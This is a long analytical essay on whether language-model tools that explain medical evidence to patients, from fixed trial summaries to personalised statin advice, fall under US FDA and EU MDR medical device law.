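# When a language model that explains medical evidence to patients becomes a regulated medical device

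## Tools that explain medical evidence, and the laws that could apply to them

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to write replies to requests. People now ask language models to explain medical evidence, such as the results of a clinical trial, the guidelines that doctors follow, or the figures on a laboratory report. An explainer tool is software that uses a language model to explain this evidence to people who are not clinicians.

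The United States and the European Union both regulate some software as a medical device, as they do pacemakers and insulin pumps. Software counts as a device when its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, prevent or otherwise manage disease. Tools that explain medical evidence fall between a program that calculates a patient's insulin dose, which is a device, and a printed leaflet about cholesterol, which is not. Whether a particular tool is a device depends on its inputs, its outputs, who reads those outputs and what the maker says the product is for.

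### What the tools take in and give back

Plain-language summaries are older than chatbots and don't need a language model. Taylor & Francis' *Plain Language Reviews open up the latest medical research* describes two of the publisher's formats, a summary of a single publication, introduced in 2023, and a newer review that covers a wider body of research. NIHR Evidence's *People take prescribed statins more reliably after discussing their advantages and disadvantages*, a British example, explains a research review on statins, which lower cholesterol. It cautions that although statins reduce disease across a population at moderate risk, "the benefits for an individual are less clear-cut". A notice at the top says the summary is more than five years old. Readers enter no information about themselves, and they all get the same text.

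A dedicated explainer tool generates text for a narrow task. *Paper Plain* (2022) presents an early research prototype. When a reader opens a medical paper in it, a side pane lists questions a lay reader might have, each with a short generated answer in plain language. Clicking a question takes the reader to the passage of the paper that holds the answer. Stanford radiologists built RadGPT, the subject of Stanford University's *New AI tool helps patients decode their radiology reports* (2025), to help patients with their questions about X-rays, MRI scans and other imaging. It explains findings about the reader, which in a report on a sore knee may read "mild intrasubstance degeneration of the posterior horn of the medial meniscus", whereas Paper Plain explains published studies of other people.

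General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, are sold for use on any subject and also answer health questions. The user can ask about a trial, paste in the trial report, or add symptoms and recent blood results. Nobody chooses the source material beforehand or checks the answer before the user sees it.

A health mode is a part of such a chatbot offered specifically for health questions, often with a link to the user's records. OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health in January 2026 and began opening it to adult users across the United States on 23 July. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), users can connect medical records from US hospital systems and Apple Health, which gathers data from phones and wearables. ChatGPT can then compare a new test result with earlier ones, summarise what has changed since the last appointment, put a visit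 note into plain language, or go through the factors relevant to the options a doctor has discussed. In one screenshot in the announcement, ChatGPT notes that the user has missed a workout and suggests an evening walk of 25 minutes.

During early testing of ChatGPT's dedicated health space, people with access held more than 70% of their health-related conversations outside it. OpenAI responded by letting ChatGPT draw on connected records in any conversation, if the user permits it, so an answer about restaurants can now take a dietary restriction into account. Ubergizmo's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Health To Mac, Android, And More Platforms* (2026) reported that in mid-November 2026 the feature was still limited to the United States, with Mac and Android versions on the way.

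Microsoft also has a health mode, where users can ask what their symptoms might mean or what their lab results show, and connect their own data for more personal answers. *About Copilot Health* says the product is "not intended to diagnose or treat medical conditions". OpenAI used nearly the same words at launch in *Introducing ChatGPT Health*. The wording closely follows the legal definition of a device, and people dispute whether it keeps ChatGPT Health outside that definition.

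### How many people ask

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults in June 2026, in which 34% said they ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. Many of those reasons concern the user's own case, such as working out what is causing symptoms (25% of adults), learning more about a doctor's diagnosis (22%) and understanding lab results (20%). Chatbots are also used by 22% of adults to look for information about treatments. Nearly all of these health users find the answers at least somewhat helpful, though their ratings don't measure accuracy. Only 29% would be very or extremely comfortable sharing personal health information with a chatbot, and 26% would be not too or not at all comfortable.

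Regular use is somewhat lower but has grown fast. In a May 2026 poll by the health policy organisation KFF (2026), 29% of US adults said they turn to AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. By OpenAI's own count, more than 300 million people a week bring health-related questions to ChatGPT. The figure was 230 million in January, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. The count includes people asking about healthier routines as well as disease.

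### One statin trial in five versions

One trial can illustrate how the laws differ. Researchers presented STAREE, an Australian trial of a statin in older people, at the European Society of Cardiology's congress in August 2026. The European Society of Cardiology (2026) described the participants as aged 70 or over, with no known cardiovascular disease, diabetes or dementia. The trial randomly assigned 9,971 of them to 40 mg of atorvastatin a day or a placebo and followed them for a median of 5.9 years. The society reported that major cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes, occurred in 6.0% of the atorvastatin group and 8.3% of the placebo group, with a hazard ratio of 0.70. A hazard ratio compares the rate of events in two groups over time, so 0.70 means the rate was 30% lower with the drug.

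The drug did not significantly improve disability-free survival, the time people lived without dementia or lasting physical disability. Some adverse events were modestly more common with the drug, according to Epocrates' *ESC Congress 2026* (2026), a synopsis for clinicians.

Even a short summary of this trial involves choices. "Thirty percent fewer events" and "2.3 fewer people in every hundred" are both correct. The second means that about 43 people would have to take the drug for six years for one of them to avoid an event. Most readers will find the first wording more persuasive. Directiveness is how strongly an output pushes the user towards a particular action, and a text can be directive without containing any advice.

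Suppose a 74-year-old woman has heard about the trial and wants to understand it. An explainer tool for her could take five forms.

1. A fixed summary. A language model drafts a page on STAREE, and an editor checks it against the published paper and corrects it. She reads what everyone else reads.

2. Free answers about the trial. She can put any question to the tool, such as what a placebo is, why the trial left out people with diabetes, or what side effects the researchers recorded. The tool writes each answer on the spot, and no editor checks it. Her questions may show what worries her, but the tool does not ask for facts about her.

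3. Evidence filtered by what she enters. She gives her age, sex and diagnoses, and the tool selects the studies that match. If she enters diabetes, STAREE drops out, because the trial enrolled nobody known to have it, and studies of people with diabetes take its place. The tool still describes groups of patients, but she sees only the groups that resemble her.

4. An account of how the evidence applies to her own results. She uploads her cholesterol values, blood pressure readings and medication list, and the tool relates them to the trial.

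5. An instruction. The tool tells her to start atorvastatin, to stop the statin she already takes, or to change the dose.

Version 4 requires reasoning that the earlier versions do not. The trial reports an average, but the benefit for one person depends on her risk before treatment. If the drug lowers everyone's rate of events by the same 30%, a person with a 15% risk over six years gains roughly four percentage points, while a person with a 4% risk gains roughly one. The tool has to estimate her risk from her records and assume that the average effect holds for someone like her. The estimate or the assumption can be wrong even if every statement about the trial is correct. The records can also be wrong. OpenAI warns users of its health mode that a medication may stay listed after they stop taking it.

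Versions 3 to 5 all give patient-specific output, meaning output that depends on facts about one person. Version 4 could give the woman her expected gain, about four points, and leave the decision to her and her doctor, whereas version 5 makes the decision for her. The difference may be small in practice, because an explanation that emphasizes her high cholesterol and mentions the side effects only briefly comes close to an instruction.

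The maker of a dedicated tool can build only one of these versions. A general-purpose chatbot can move from version 2 to version 5 within a few minutes, as the user adds her age, then her lab results, and finally asks what she should do. Its maker can train it to hold back at some point, but the product has no fixed place on the list.

### Rules before sale and liability after harm

Two bodies of law could apply to these tools: device law before sale and liability law after harm. Device law deals with the product and everyone likely to use it. Before offering the product to anyone, the maker has to work out whether it is a device and, if it is, meet the requirements for its type. Under liability law, an injured person sues, and a court looks at what happened to that person and decides whether the maker must pay.

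In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces device law. Its *Device Software Functions Including Mobile Medical Applications* explains that the agency looks at each function of a program separately, whatever phone or computer it runs on, so one app can contain both a function that is a device and one that is not. The agency sorts software functions into three groups: those that are not devices, those that are devices and pose enough risk for active oversight, and those that may legally be devices but pose so little risk that it chooses not to enforce the requirements, a policy it calls enforcement discretion. Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, noted that on 6 January the agency relaxed its guidance on decision support, which is software that offers recommendations on preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.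 They argued that many generative AI tools that would probably have needed the agency's sign-off before could now reach clinics without it.

The EU regulates medical devices under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which it adopted in 2017 and which has applied since May 2021. For all but the lowest-risk products, the maker must hire a notified body, a private organisation that an EU state has designated to assess devices before they are sold. If satisfied, the notified body issues a certificate, and the maker can put the CE mark on the product and sell it throughout the EU. No single EU agency clears devices for sale, but national authorities supervise the notified bodies and enforce the rules on the market.

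The cost of regulation to a device's maker depends mostly on the device's risk class. US law has three classes. Most class I devices need no review before sale. Most class II devices need FDA clearance, which the maker usually gets by showing that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Class III devices need premarket approval, normally based on clinical trials. A low- or moderate-risk product with no equivalent on the market can use a separate route called De Novo, which a maker of explainer tools might well need. The MDR has four classes (I, IIa, IIb and III). The maker of an ordinary class I product declares for itself that the product meets the rules, but from class IIa upwards a notified body has to agree, so the step from I to IIa is the expensive one for a small software company.

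The MDR also requires the maker to carry out a clinical evaluation of every device, whatever its class. For an explainer tool, comparing its summaries with the original papers would probably not be enough, since a patient can misread an accurate summary and act on the misreading.

A device maker also needs a quality system, a set of written procedures for design, testing, suppliers, complaints and changes. These procedures are hard to apply to many explainer tools because these tools run on a model that another company supplies and updates, and each update can alter the answers. The FDA does not ask for a new evaluation after minor, iterative software changes, but the maker has to judge whether a new model counts as a minor change and record why.

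Finally, the maker must report serious incidents. In the United States, it generally has 30 days to report after learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The MDR, as the EU adopted it, allows 15 days for most serious incidents and less for deaths. If someone stops a statin after reading version 1 and has a heart attack, the maker can look up exactly what that person read. With version 2, it needs a log of the conversation to do this, and it may never hear of the heart attack.

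A patient can win a lawsuit even if none of these duties applies and no regulator ever treated the product as a device. She might claim negligence, which requires proof that the maker was careless, or strict liability, which holds a maker responsible for harm from a defective product without that proof. In both cases she has to show that the explanation caused her injury. For strict liability, she also has to persuade a court that an explanation can be a defective product.

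Device review can protect a maker from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that FDA premarket approval bars many state-law claims about a device's safety. That protection comes with class III approval. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had already declined to extend it to a device that reached the market by showing substantial equivalence.

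## Intended use: whose purpose makes software a medical device

In both American and European law, whether software is a medical device depends on the use intended by the company selling it. A woman who asks an explainer tool about statins may well be deciding whether to take one, but her medical purpose doesn't make the tool a medical device. The two systems differ over what evidence can show the company's intent, and therefore over how much a company gains by writing "not for diagnosis" on its product.

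### Objective intent in the United States

Section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device as an instrument, machine, implant or similar article "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or intended to cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or any function of the body. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), guidance on fitness and lifestyle products, quotes this definition along with a newer exception for certain software functions. Every part of the definition depends on intention, so a thermometer is a device if it is sold for checking fevers but not if it is sold for checking roast meat.

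The current text of 21 CFR 801.4, the FDA's regulation on intended use, defines it as the "objective intent of the persons legally responsible for the labeling of an article" (eCFR, *Meaning of intended uses*, 2021). The intent is objective in that the private thoughts of the company's staff do not determine it. In a 2013 prosecution of a shop that sold synthetic drugs, the judge told jurors to decide what a reasonable person would conclude the seller intended, based on all the relevant information.

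Evidence of intended use can come from the company's claims, the product's design and the circumstances of its sale. The FDA gave examples of each in the Federal Register (2021) when it amended the regulation. Claims include labels, advertisements and anything the company's representatives say or write. Claims alone can be enough, as when a court held that honey was a drug because its seller promoted it as a panacea. A product's name can also count, and the FDA's example was "CardioCalm".

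Design counts as evidence of intended use because a product may suit another use better than the one on its label. For example, a stent, a tube that holds open a passage in the body, might have dimensions that fit another purpose but not its stated one. If a company locks a function in its software, the FDA may leave that function out of its review, but the company must obtain any required authorisation before unlocking it.

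In a case about latex gloves, the court inferred intended use from the circumstances of sale. The manufacturer argued that it did not intend the gloves for medical procedures. But its only customer, the US government, bought them only for medical use, and the cornstarch stored with them was a type used only with medical gloves. The court found overwhelming evidence that the gloves were devices.

Some companies and trade groups wanted the FDA to determine intended use only from promotional claims. The agency refused because a company could then escape regulation by making no claims or false ones. It quoted the four dissenting Supreme Court justices in a tobacco case, who wrote that the Act "does not use the word 'claimed'; it uses the word 'intended'". The majority had left the question open, but the FDA could also cite a long line of lower-court decisions that supported its position.

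It is less clear whether a manufacturer's knowledge of how customers use a product should count towards its intended use. Under a former sentence of the regulation, quoted in Reed Smith's *FDA Clarifies Evidence and Knowledge Requirements in Intended Use Final Rule*, a manufacturer that "knows, or has knowledge of facts that would give him notice" of an unlabelled use had to supply adequate labelling for that use. Manufacturers objected because doctors may lawfully use an authorised device for something its label doesn't mention, and often do.

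In 2021 the FDA deleted the sentence and added that a firm does not intend a new use of an authorised device "based solely on that firm's knowledge" that health care providers use it that way. The Washington Legal Foundation, which campaigns for business, argues in *The FDA's Intended Use Regulations Should Not Restrict Actions* (2022) that the same reasoning applies to sales and distribution data that reveal demand for an unapproved use. The FDA generally leaves doctors free to judge what suits an individual patient. If knowing about a new use counted as intending it, a manufacturer would have to seek authorisation or write new labelling whenever it learned that a doctor had chosen one.

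The proviso is narrow. It protects only products that a company can already lawfully sell for at least one medical use, and the FDA ruled out extending it to other products in a footnote to the Federal Register notice. It also concerns use by health care providers. A new explainer tool sold to the public has no authorised medical use, and its users are patients.

The regulation also covers distributors and sellers, who must supply labelling for any use they intend that differs from the original maker's. So if a start-up sells a general language model as a way to interpret cholesterol results, the start-up's intent determines whether its product is a medical device, even if the model's developer intended no medical use.

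### Intended purpose in the European Union

Under Article 2(1) of the MDR, a medical device is an instrument, software or other article that the manufacturer intends for one or more specific medical purposes. These include the diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, prediction, prognosis and treatment of disease. Article 2(12) defines intended purpose as the use for which a device is intended according to the manufacturer's data on the label, in the instructions for use, in promotional or sales materials or statements, or in the clinical evaluation, which is the manufacturer's assessment of the clinical evidence for its product.

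Article 2(12) has a closed list of evidence, while the American regulation leaves its list open. *CJEU judgment redraws the perimeter of EU medical device rules* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's account of a recent case, derives two formal conditions from Article 2(12): the data must come from the manufacturer, and they must appear in one of the listed places. Customers' habits and the circumstances of sale are not on the list.

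Article 7 prohibits misleading claims about a device's purpose, safety or performance, in words, names, pictures or other signs. This includes suggesting uses beyond the intended purpose on which the conformity assessment, the check before sale, was based. A company can't have a tool assessed for explaining guidelines on statins and then advertise it for choosing a dose. However, Article 7 applies only to devices. If a company maintains that its tool is not a device, misleading advertising falls under general consumer law, though the same advertising may help to prove that the tool is a device.

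The leading case on the manufacturer's purpose is *Brain Products* (C-219/11), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in November 2012 under the directive that preceded the MDR. It concerned ActiveTwo, a system that records electrical signals from the brain, heart and muscles. According to Covington's *CJEU Clarifies Medical Device Borderline* (2012), the Dutch company BioSemi sold it to researchers studying cognition and had not designed it for diagnosis or treatment. Brain Products, a competitor, sued in Germany, arguing that the system was a medical device regardless of its intended use and needed certification, according to Building Better Healthcare's *Court ruling on medical device classification closes regulatory loophole*. Two courts in Hamburg ruled against Brain Products. Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, was less sure and referred the question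 to the Court of Justice in April 2011 in its *Vorlage an den Gerichtshof der Europäischen Union* (2011).

The Court held that the directive covers a product only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. The directive's wording supported Brain Products, because the definition included investigating a physiological process, which ActiveTwo does, and did not require the investigation to be medical. But the Court reasoned that there would be no justification for certifying, for example, sports equipment that measures how organs work without any medical use.

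The Advocate General, who advised the Court in the case, had thought, however, that a product which by its nature can serve only medical purposes is a device even if the manufacturer does not describe it as one, according to William Fry's *Advocate General Clarifies Definition of Medical Devices*. ActiveTwo had a real use in research, so the case did not depend on this point. A commentary in Hospital Pharmacy Europe said it was not yet clear how courts would treat a plainly medical product whose manufacturer avoided calling it medical.

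In *Diagramm Halbach*, decided on 2 July 2026, the Court considered the opposite problem, a product with medical-sounding advertising and no medical function. Zebra Technologies made blank wristbands for identifying patients. Its promotional material cited figures on medication errors and said the wristbands helped staff give the right drug to the right patient. Sidley's *Is my product a medical device?* explains that the Court separated statements about what a product is used for from background that merely helps to sell it. The only use described in Zebra's material was identification. The Court also required that the product be objectively capable of performing a medical function, and a blank wristband only identifies its wearer, as a name badge does. A product is therefore a medical device only if the manufacturer's own data give it a medical purpose and it can actually perform a medical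 function.

### A disclaimer beside an invitation

Suppose a company sells version 4 of the statin tool, which relates the evidence to a user's own results. A disclaimer at the bottom of the screen states that the tool is not for diagnosis or treatment, but the company's advertisement invites people to upload their cholesterol results and find out whether they need a statin.

American courts have often dealt with labels that contradict the rest of the evidence. Sellers have labeled cocaine substitutes as incense "not for drug use", synthetic marijuana as "not for human consumption", and the active ingredients of Viagra and Cialis as "for research only". The courts rejected these labels each time. In the incense case, the court said that self-serving labels cannot "mask the vendor's true intent as indicated by the overall circumstances".

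These were crude deceptions, whereas the company selling the statin tool may sincerely want its users to see a doctor. The cases establish that a disclaimer is not conclusive, but it can still be useful evidence of intended use. It supports the other evidence if the tool also declines to recommend a drug and the advertising promises only help in preparing for an appointment. In the example, the disclaimer carries no weight because the advertisement contradicts it.

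A European court would probably reach the same result in fewer steps. The disclaimer and the advertisement both come from the manufacturer, and both appear in places that Article 2(12) lists. According to Osborne Clarke, the Court reads such statements from the recipient's point of view. A patient who reads that the tool will tell her whether she needs a statin will expect it to do so. An advertisement that said only that heart disease kills many people, or that patients often misunderstand their results, would count for much less after *Diagramm Halbach*, because it doesn't describe a use of the tool.

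### A wristband that estimates blood pressure

A company can also remove every medical claim and still sell something that looks medical. The FDA took up such a case in 2025 with Whoop, which makes fitness wristbands. Whoop sold Blood Pressure Insights as a wellness feature, without FDA authorisation. The wearer calibrates the feature once with an ordinary cuff. The feature then estimates blood pressure each morning from heart rate, heart rate variability and blood flow during sleep, according to SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*.

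The FDA objected in a warning letter of 14 July 2025, *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (2025). It reasoned that a blood pressure estimate is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high and low blood pressure, so a product that supplies the estimate is intended for diagnosis. It had already cleared other blood pressure monitors as devices even though their labels mentioned neither condition. The design also suggested a diagnostic purpose, since Whoop displayed the reading on a gauge whose green, yellow and orange zones showed a target range. Whoop's website also advertised "medical-grade" insights.

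Whoop had included disclaimers, but the FDA found them "insufficient to outweigh" what the product was by design. It said some people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension, which it took as proof that the disclaimers did not work. The FDA also did not accept that the feature was low-risk, because a falsely low reading could reassure someone with hypertension and delay treatment, which could eventually lead to a stroke or heart attack.

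WHOOP replied in *We Stand By Our Blood Pressure Insights Feature* that the feature was a wellness tool. It relied on the 21st Century Cures Act, which excludes software for encouraging a healthy lifestyle from the definition of a device if the software is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The company added that it tells members at sign-up and again in the app that the feature is not for medical decisions. A month after the letter, it was still refusing to switch the feature off, Bloomberg Law reported in *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025).

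Lawyers also criticised the letter. *Blood Pressure Rising* (Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger, 2025) called the FDA's approach aggressive and noted that the health secretary had told Congress a few weeks earlier that he wanted all Americans to use wearables. The idea of inherent association does need a limit, because heart rate is also associated with disease, yet the FDA treats monitoring it during exercise as a wellness use. Blood pressure is different mainly because most people have little reason to know it apart from their health. Whoop had weakened its own case on this point by conceding in an article that researchers know little about how blood pressure affects sleep or athletic performance.

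In January 2026 the FDA revised its policy, a change that Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) describes as a departure from the position behind the letter. A product that estimates blood pressure without piercing the skin can now count as a wellness product if the company intends the output solely for wellness. The product must not replace an authorised device or guide treatment, and if its values look like clinical ones, the company must have validated them. References to specific diseases or diagnostic thresholds, or claims of "medical grade" quality, disqualify it. The product may tell a user that seeing a professional could help, as long as it doesn't name a disease or call the reading abnormal.

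The FDA closed the case on 17 June 2026 with a letter, *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (2026). Whoop had changed both the feature and its labelling, and the agency said it did not intend to enforce the device requirements against the product "as modified". It did not say that the feature had stopped being a device. The FDA applies its wellness policy to low-risk products without examining whether they are legally devices. No court ruled on the argument about inherent association, so the FDA could use it again for a product outside the wellness policy.

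An explainer tool for statins would usually be outside it, because the tool has to name a disease and discuss a treatment. The argument would be strongest against version 4, because an estimate of how much this woman stands to gain from atorvastatin has little use except in deciding whether she should take it. It would be weaker against version 2, which answers questions about a trial that a student or a journalist might also ask.

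In Europe, the original Whoop feature would have met the requirement of a medical function, since doctors use blood pressure to diagnose hypertension. The dispute would have been about the stated purpose, and the "medical-grade" claim would have hurt Whoop there too. Without that claim, Whoop would have had a good chance of avoiding regulation by consistently describing the feature as a fitness aid. *Brain Products* allows for sports equipment that measures the body without being a medical device, and a recital of the MDR states that software intended for lifestyle and well-being purposes is not a device. The Advocate General's reservation would not have helped a regulator much, because it covers products whose only possible use is medical.

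### A use the company knows about but never promotes

Suppose a company sells a language model for drafting and searching text. Its logs show that many customers paste in laboratory results and ask what they mean. The company never mentions health in its advertising.

The 2021 proviso does not protect this company, so the FDA may treat its knowledge as evidence of intent, but knowledge alone would be weak evidence. The courts in the drug cases had more evidence than that. One defendant sold unlabeled balloons of nitrous oxide in the car park at a rock concert, where buyers could tell from the setting what they were for. The shop that sold synthetic marijuana as incense knew that its customers consumed it, and the product had an obvious effect on the mind. A program that drafts letters and searches documents has many non-medical uses, so a reasonable person could not infer a medical purpose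 merely because some customers use it for one.

Intended use is easier to infer once the company acts on what it knows. If it tests the model on laboratory reports, adds a button for explaining results, or lets users connect their hospital records, as OpenAI has done with ChatGPT Health, the evidence includes the product's design as well as the company's knowledge. The regulation allows for a product's intended uses to change after it goes on sale.

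The logs are not evidence of intended purpose under Article 2(12), because they are not among the sources it lists. The company has supplied no data that point to a medical purpose. A published figure for how many people ask the model about their health would probably be background, like Zebra's figures on medication errors. A promotional video in which someone uploads a blood test and receives an interpretation would count, because it shows a use. The model's ability to interpret blood tests is not itself an intended purpose. Sidley cautiously compares this ability to that of the wristbands, which hospitals could print with patient data after delivery. That possibility did not affect the Court's view of what the manufacturer had supplied.

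### Where a disclaimer has more force

A disclaimer carries more weight in the European Union than in the United States. In the EU, it is part of the manufacturer's material that defines the product's purpose, and if the rest of that material agrees with it, a regulator has little other evidence to rely on. In the United States, the FDA can weigh the disclaimer against other relevant evidence, including the product's design, its customers and how it is sold.

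The American approach developed in cases against sellers who disguised drugs as something else and would have escaped liability under a rule that trusted labels. European certification starts from the manufacturer's declared purpose and tests whether the product achieves it and whether the benefit to patients outweighs the risk. A research instrument such as ActiveTwo has no benefit to patients to weigh against the risk. The Advocate General also warned that if objective features alone made something a device, companies could not sell products designed for research.

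Still, Osborne Clarke caution that a European manufacturer cannot take a product outside the MDR by removing medical language if the product otherwise meets the definition. This is hard to reconcile with a test that requires a stated medical purpose, unless the remaining description still states one. Version 4's description almost certainly would, because the manufacturer has to instruct users to enter their cholesterol and blood pressure and explain that the tool will estimate what a statin would do for them. Those instructions describe a medical use, even with a disclaimer beside them. Versions 1 and 2 are easier to describe as education, so a disclaimer on them is more likely to be effective.

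In the United States, generally only the federal government can enforce the device requirements, so a weak disclaimer may go unchallenged for as long as the FDA chooses not to act. In Germany, competitors and trade associations can sue under unfair competition law over a missing certification. Both *Brain Products* and *Diagramm Halbach* began with private lawsuits.

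## US law: patient education, enforcement discretion and advice to patients

Whether the FDA regulates a tool that explains medical information often depends on who reads the output. For example, a program that matches cholesterol results to published studies can be exempt if a doctor reads the output but count as a device if the patient does.

### The FDA's three lists

The FDA divides software functions into three groups: non-devices, functions under enforcement discretion and functions under active oversight. Its *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022) lists examples of each. The agency first issued the policy in 2013, when mobile apps were the new technology, and the 2022 version is current.

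The FDA's *Examples of Software Functions That Are NOT Medical Devices* lists reference works, including medical dictionaries, searchable copies of textbooks and journal articles, and translations of medical terms between languages. It also lists patient education software, even if the software "filters information to patient-specific characteristics". The FDA's examples are apps that help patients work out what to ask their doctor, match them with clinical trials they might join, or identify a pill from its shape and colour.

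Educational software loses this status if its maker intends it to aid clinical decision-making. The FDA explains that phrase as helping a health professional assess a specific patient, replacing a professional's judgment, or performing "any clinical assessment". The first two concern the work of professionals. For a patient who uses software to make her own decisions, the important words are "any clinical assessment", which the list does not define.

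The FDA's examples of software under enforcement discretion come closer to advice. One program uses a checklist of symptoms to list possible conditions and advise the user when to see a professional. Another summarises any interactions in the literature between a herb and a drug that the user wants to take together. Some programs report drug interactions and side effects according to the user's age, sex, diagnosis and current medications. Others use age, sex and behavioural risk factors to select screening and preventive recommendations from "well-known and established authorities".

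The general rule behind many of these examples in the 2022 policy is that the FDA does not intend to regulate software that helps patients manage their own conditions "without providing specific treatment or treatment suggestions". For example, an app may coach someone with heart disease to eat less salt, exercise and take pills on schedule. The patient must be able to use it safely without a professional's supervision, and the maker must not intend it to replace or discourage professional care.

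The FDA's list of regulated functions consists mostly of programs that read sensors, control other devices or analyse images, such as one that assesses the risk of a skin lesion from a picture. No example on the list involves explaining research to patients. However, the 2022 policy also contains a broader rule for software that performs "patient-specific analysis" and gives patients a diagnosis or treatment recommendation specific to them. One example under that rule is a program that analyses readings from a blood glucose monitor and alerts the user when the readings leave a set range, without giving treatment advice.

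### Displaying a laboratory result and interpreting it

Section 520(o) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added through the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, excludes several kinds of software from the definition of a device. The FDA's *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060* (2019) reproduces the exclusion for laboratory results, section 520(o)(1)(D). This exclusion covers software for transferring, storing, converting and displaying results, along with general background about the test and general information about a professional's findings. It does not cover software that the maker intends to "interpret or analyze" the results.

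An app can therefore show the 74-year-old woman her LDL cholesterol result of 160 mg/dL next to a general explanation of LDL cholesterol. If the app adds that her level is high for someone with her blood pressure, it has interpreted the result. Similarly, a tool for radiology reports can define "meniscus", but it goes beyond general information if it tells the reader whether the finding explains her knee pain.

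The FDA treats software that analyses data to flag an out-of-range result as performing a device function, so even putting a mark beside an abnormal value can count. An app that shows a mark the laboratory has already printed is presumably only displaying it.

A maker might argue that putting a laboratory report into plain language counts as "converting formats". This argument is difficult to make under the FDA's guidance, which describes conversion in medical data systems as following "a preset specification". A language model generates new wording each time, and the wording can change the meaning. For example, it could describe the same number as "slightly raised" or "raised".

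### The exemption for decision support

Another exclusion, section 520(o)(1)(E), does allow software to analyse information about a patient. The software must meet four criteria, all of which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out and interprets:

1. The maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from a system such as an electrocardiograph.
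2. The maker intends it to display, analyse or print medical information, which can concern one patient or be general, as in practice guidelines and peer-reviewed studies.
3. The maker intends it to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition.
4. The maker intends the professional to be able to review the basis for the recommendations independently, and not to rely primarily on them in deciding about an individual patient.

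A statin tool can meet the first two criteria. The FDA counts a single laboratory value as medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern and fails criterion 1. The statute lists peer-reviewed studies as an example of acceptable information, so a trial such as STAREE qualifies once a journal has published it. Other sources qualify if someone has independently verified them as accurate, reliable and free of material omissions. A tool that answers from what its language model retained in training, without consulting the trial report, would have trouble showing that its input qualifies.

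Under criterion 3, the software should offer options and leave the choice to the professional. The FDA's examples include a program that lists suitable cholesterol-lowering drugs for doctors based on a patient's cholesterol levels and demographics, and one that matches a patient's medical information to peer-reviewed publications. Both are close to what an explainer tool does.

Under Criterion 4, which is about showing the evidence, the FDA recommends that the maker describe the inputs, the method, the data behind it and the validation results, and that the output point out missing information. In one FDA example, a program that ranks chemotherapy drugs using a database of clinical studies is exempt because it gives the doctor the full study reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient. In another, a similar program for depression treatments is a device because it does neither.

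A tool for patients fails criteria 3 and 4 even if it shows all this evidence, because both require the user to be a health care professional. The FDA defines one as a person whom a state or other governing body has licensed, registered or certified to administer health care. This includes pharmacists, social workers and technologists, but not a retired statistician reading about her own treatment, however well she understands trials. One of the FDA's examples of a device is a program that calculates insulin doses for a person with diabetes, which fails criterion 3 because its user is not a professional.

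### The patient question from 2017 to 2026

The FDA's first proposal was much more lenient toward software for patients. In *Clinical and Patient Decision Support Software* (2017), a draft issued a year after the Cures Act, the FDA acknowledged that recommendations to patients were "not excluded from the definition of device". But it proposed not to enforce device requirements for software that met the same four criteria, with the patient in the professional's place.

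To qualify, the software had to let the patient reach the recommendation on her own, from public sources she could understand. The agency recognised that patients and professionals need different explanations. One program that qualified helped people choose an over-the-counter cold or allergy medicine from their symptoms. Another did not qualify because it used a home blood test to adjust a patient's dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, without involving a clinician.

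In September 2019 the FDA replaced this draft with another and removed "Patient" from the title. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2019), the notice announcing it, the new approach used risk categories from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators. Lenz (2019), in *FDA Issues a Second Draft Guidance for Clinical Decision Support Software*, explained how the categories would apply to software that informs a decision without driving it:

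| Condition | Can the user review the basis? | Output for a professional | Output for a patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious or critical | Yes | Not a device | Oversight |
| Serious or critical | No | Oversight | Oversight |
| Non-serious | Yes | Not a device | Enforcement discretion |
| Non-serious | No | Enforcement discretion | Oversight |

Enforcement discretion still covered patient software, but only for non-serious conditions. A condition was non-serious if accurate treatment was important but not critical to avoiding long-term, irreversible consequences. Heart attacks and strokes often do permanent damage, so the statin tool would probably have lost the protection that the 2017 draft offered. Lenz thought the change might disappoint companies developing software for patients with serious conditions.

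The FDA adopted neither proposal in its final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, of September 2022. A short paragraph on patients states that functions which "support or provide recommendations to patients or caregivers", as opposed to professionals, "meet the definition of a device". The agency added that it supported wider access to such software and would follow its existing policies. Since then, a company seeking leniency has had to rely mainly on the policy on software functions and its lists of examples.

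Under the 2022 guidance, the FDA also regarded software for professionals as going beyond decision support if it gave a single recommendation or a risk score for a specific disease. The agency relaxed this position on 6 January 2026. It deleted the sentence about risk scores, and it now uses enforcement discretion for a single recommendation to a professional if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its new examples of enforcement discretion is software that uses weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test to predict a patient's risk of cardiovascular events for a professional. The same software would face oversight if it predicted an event within 24 hours.

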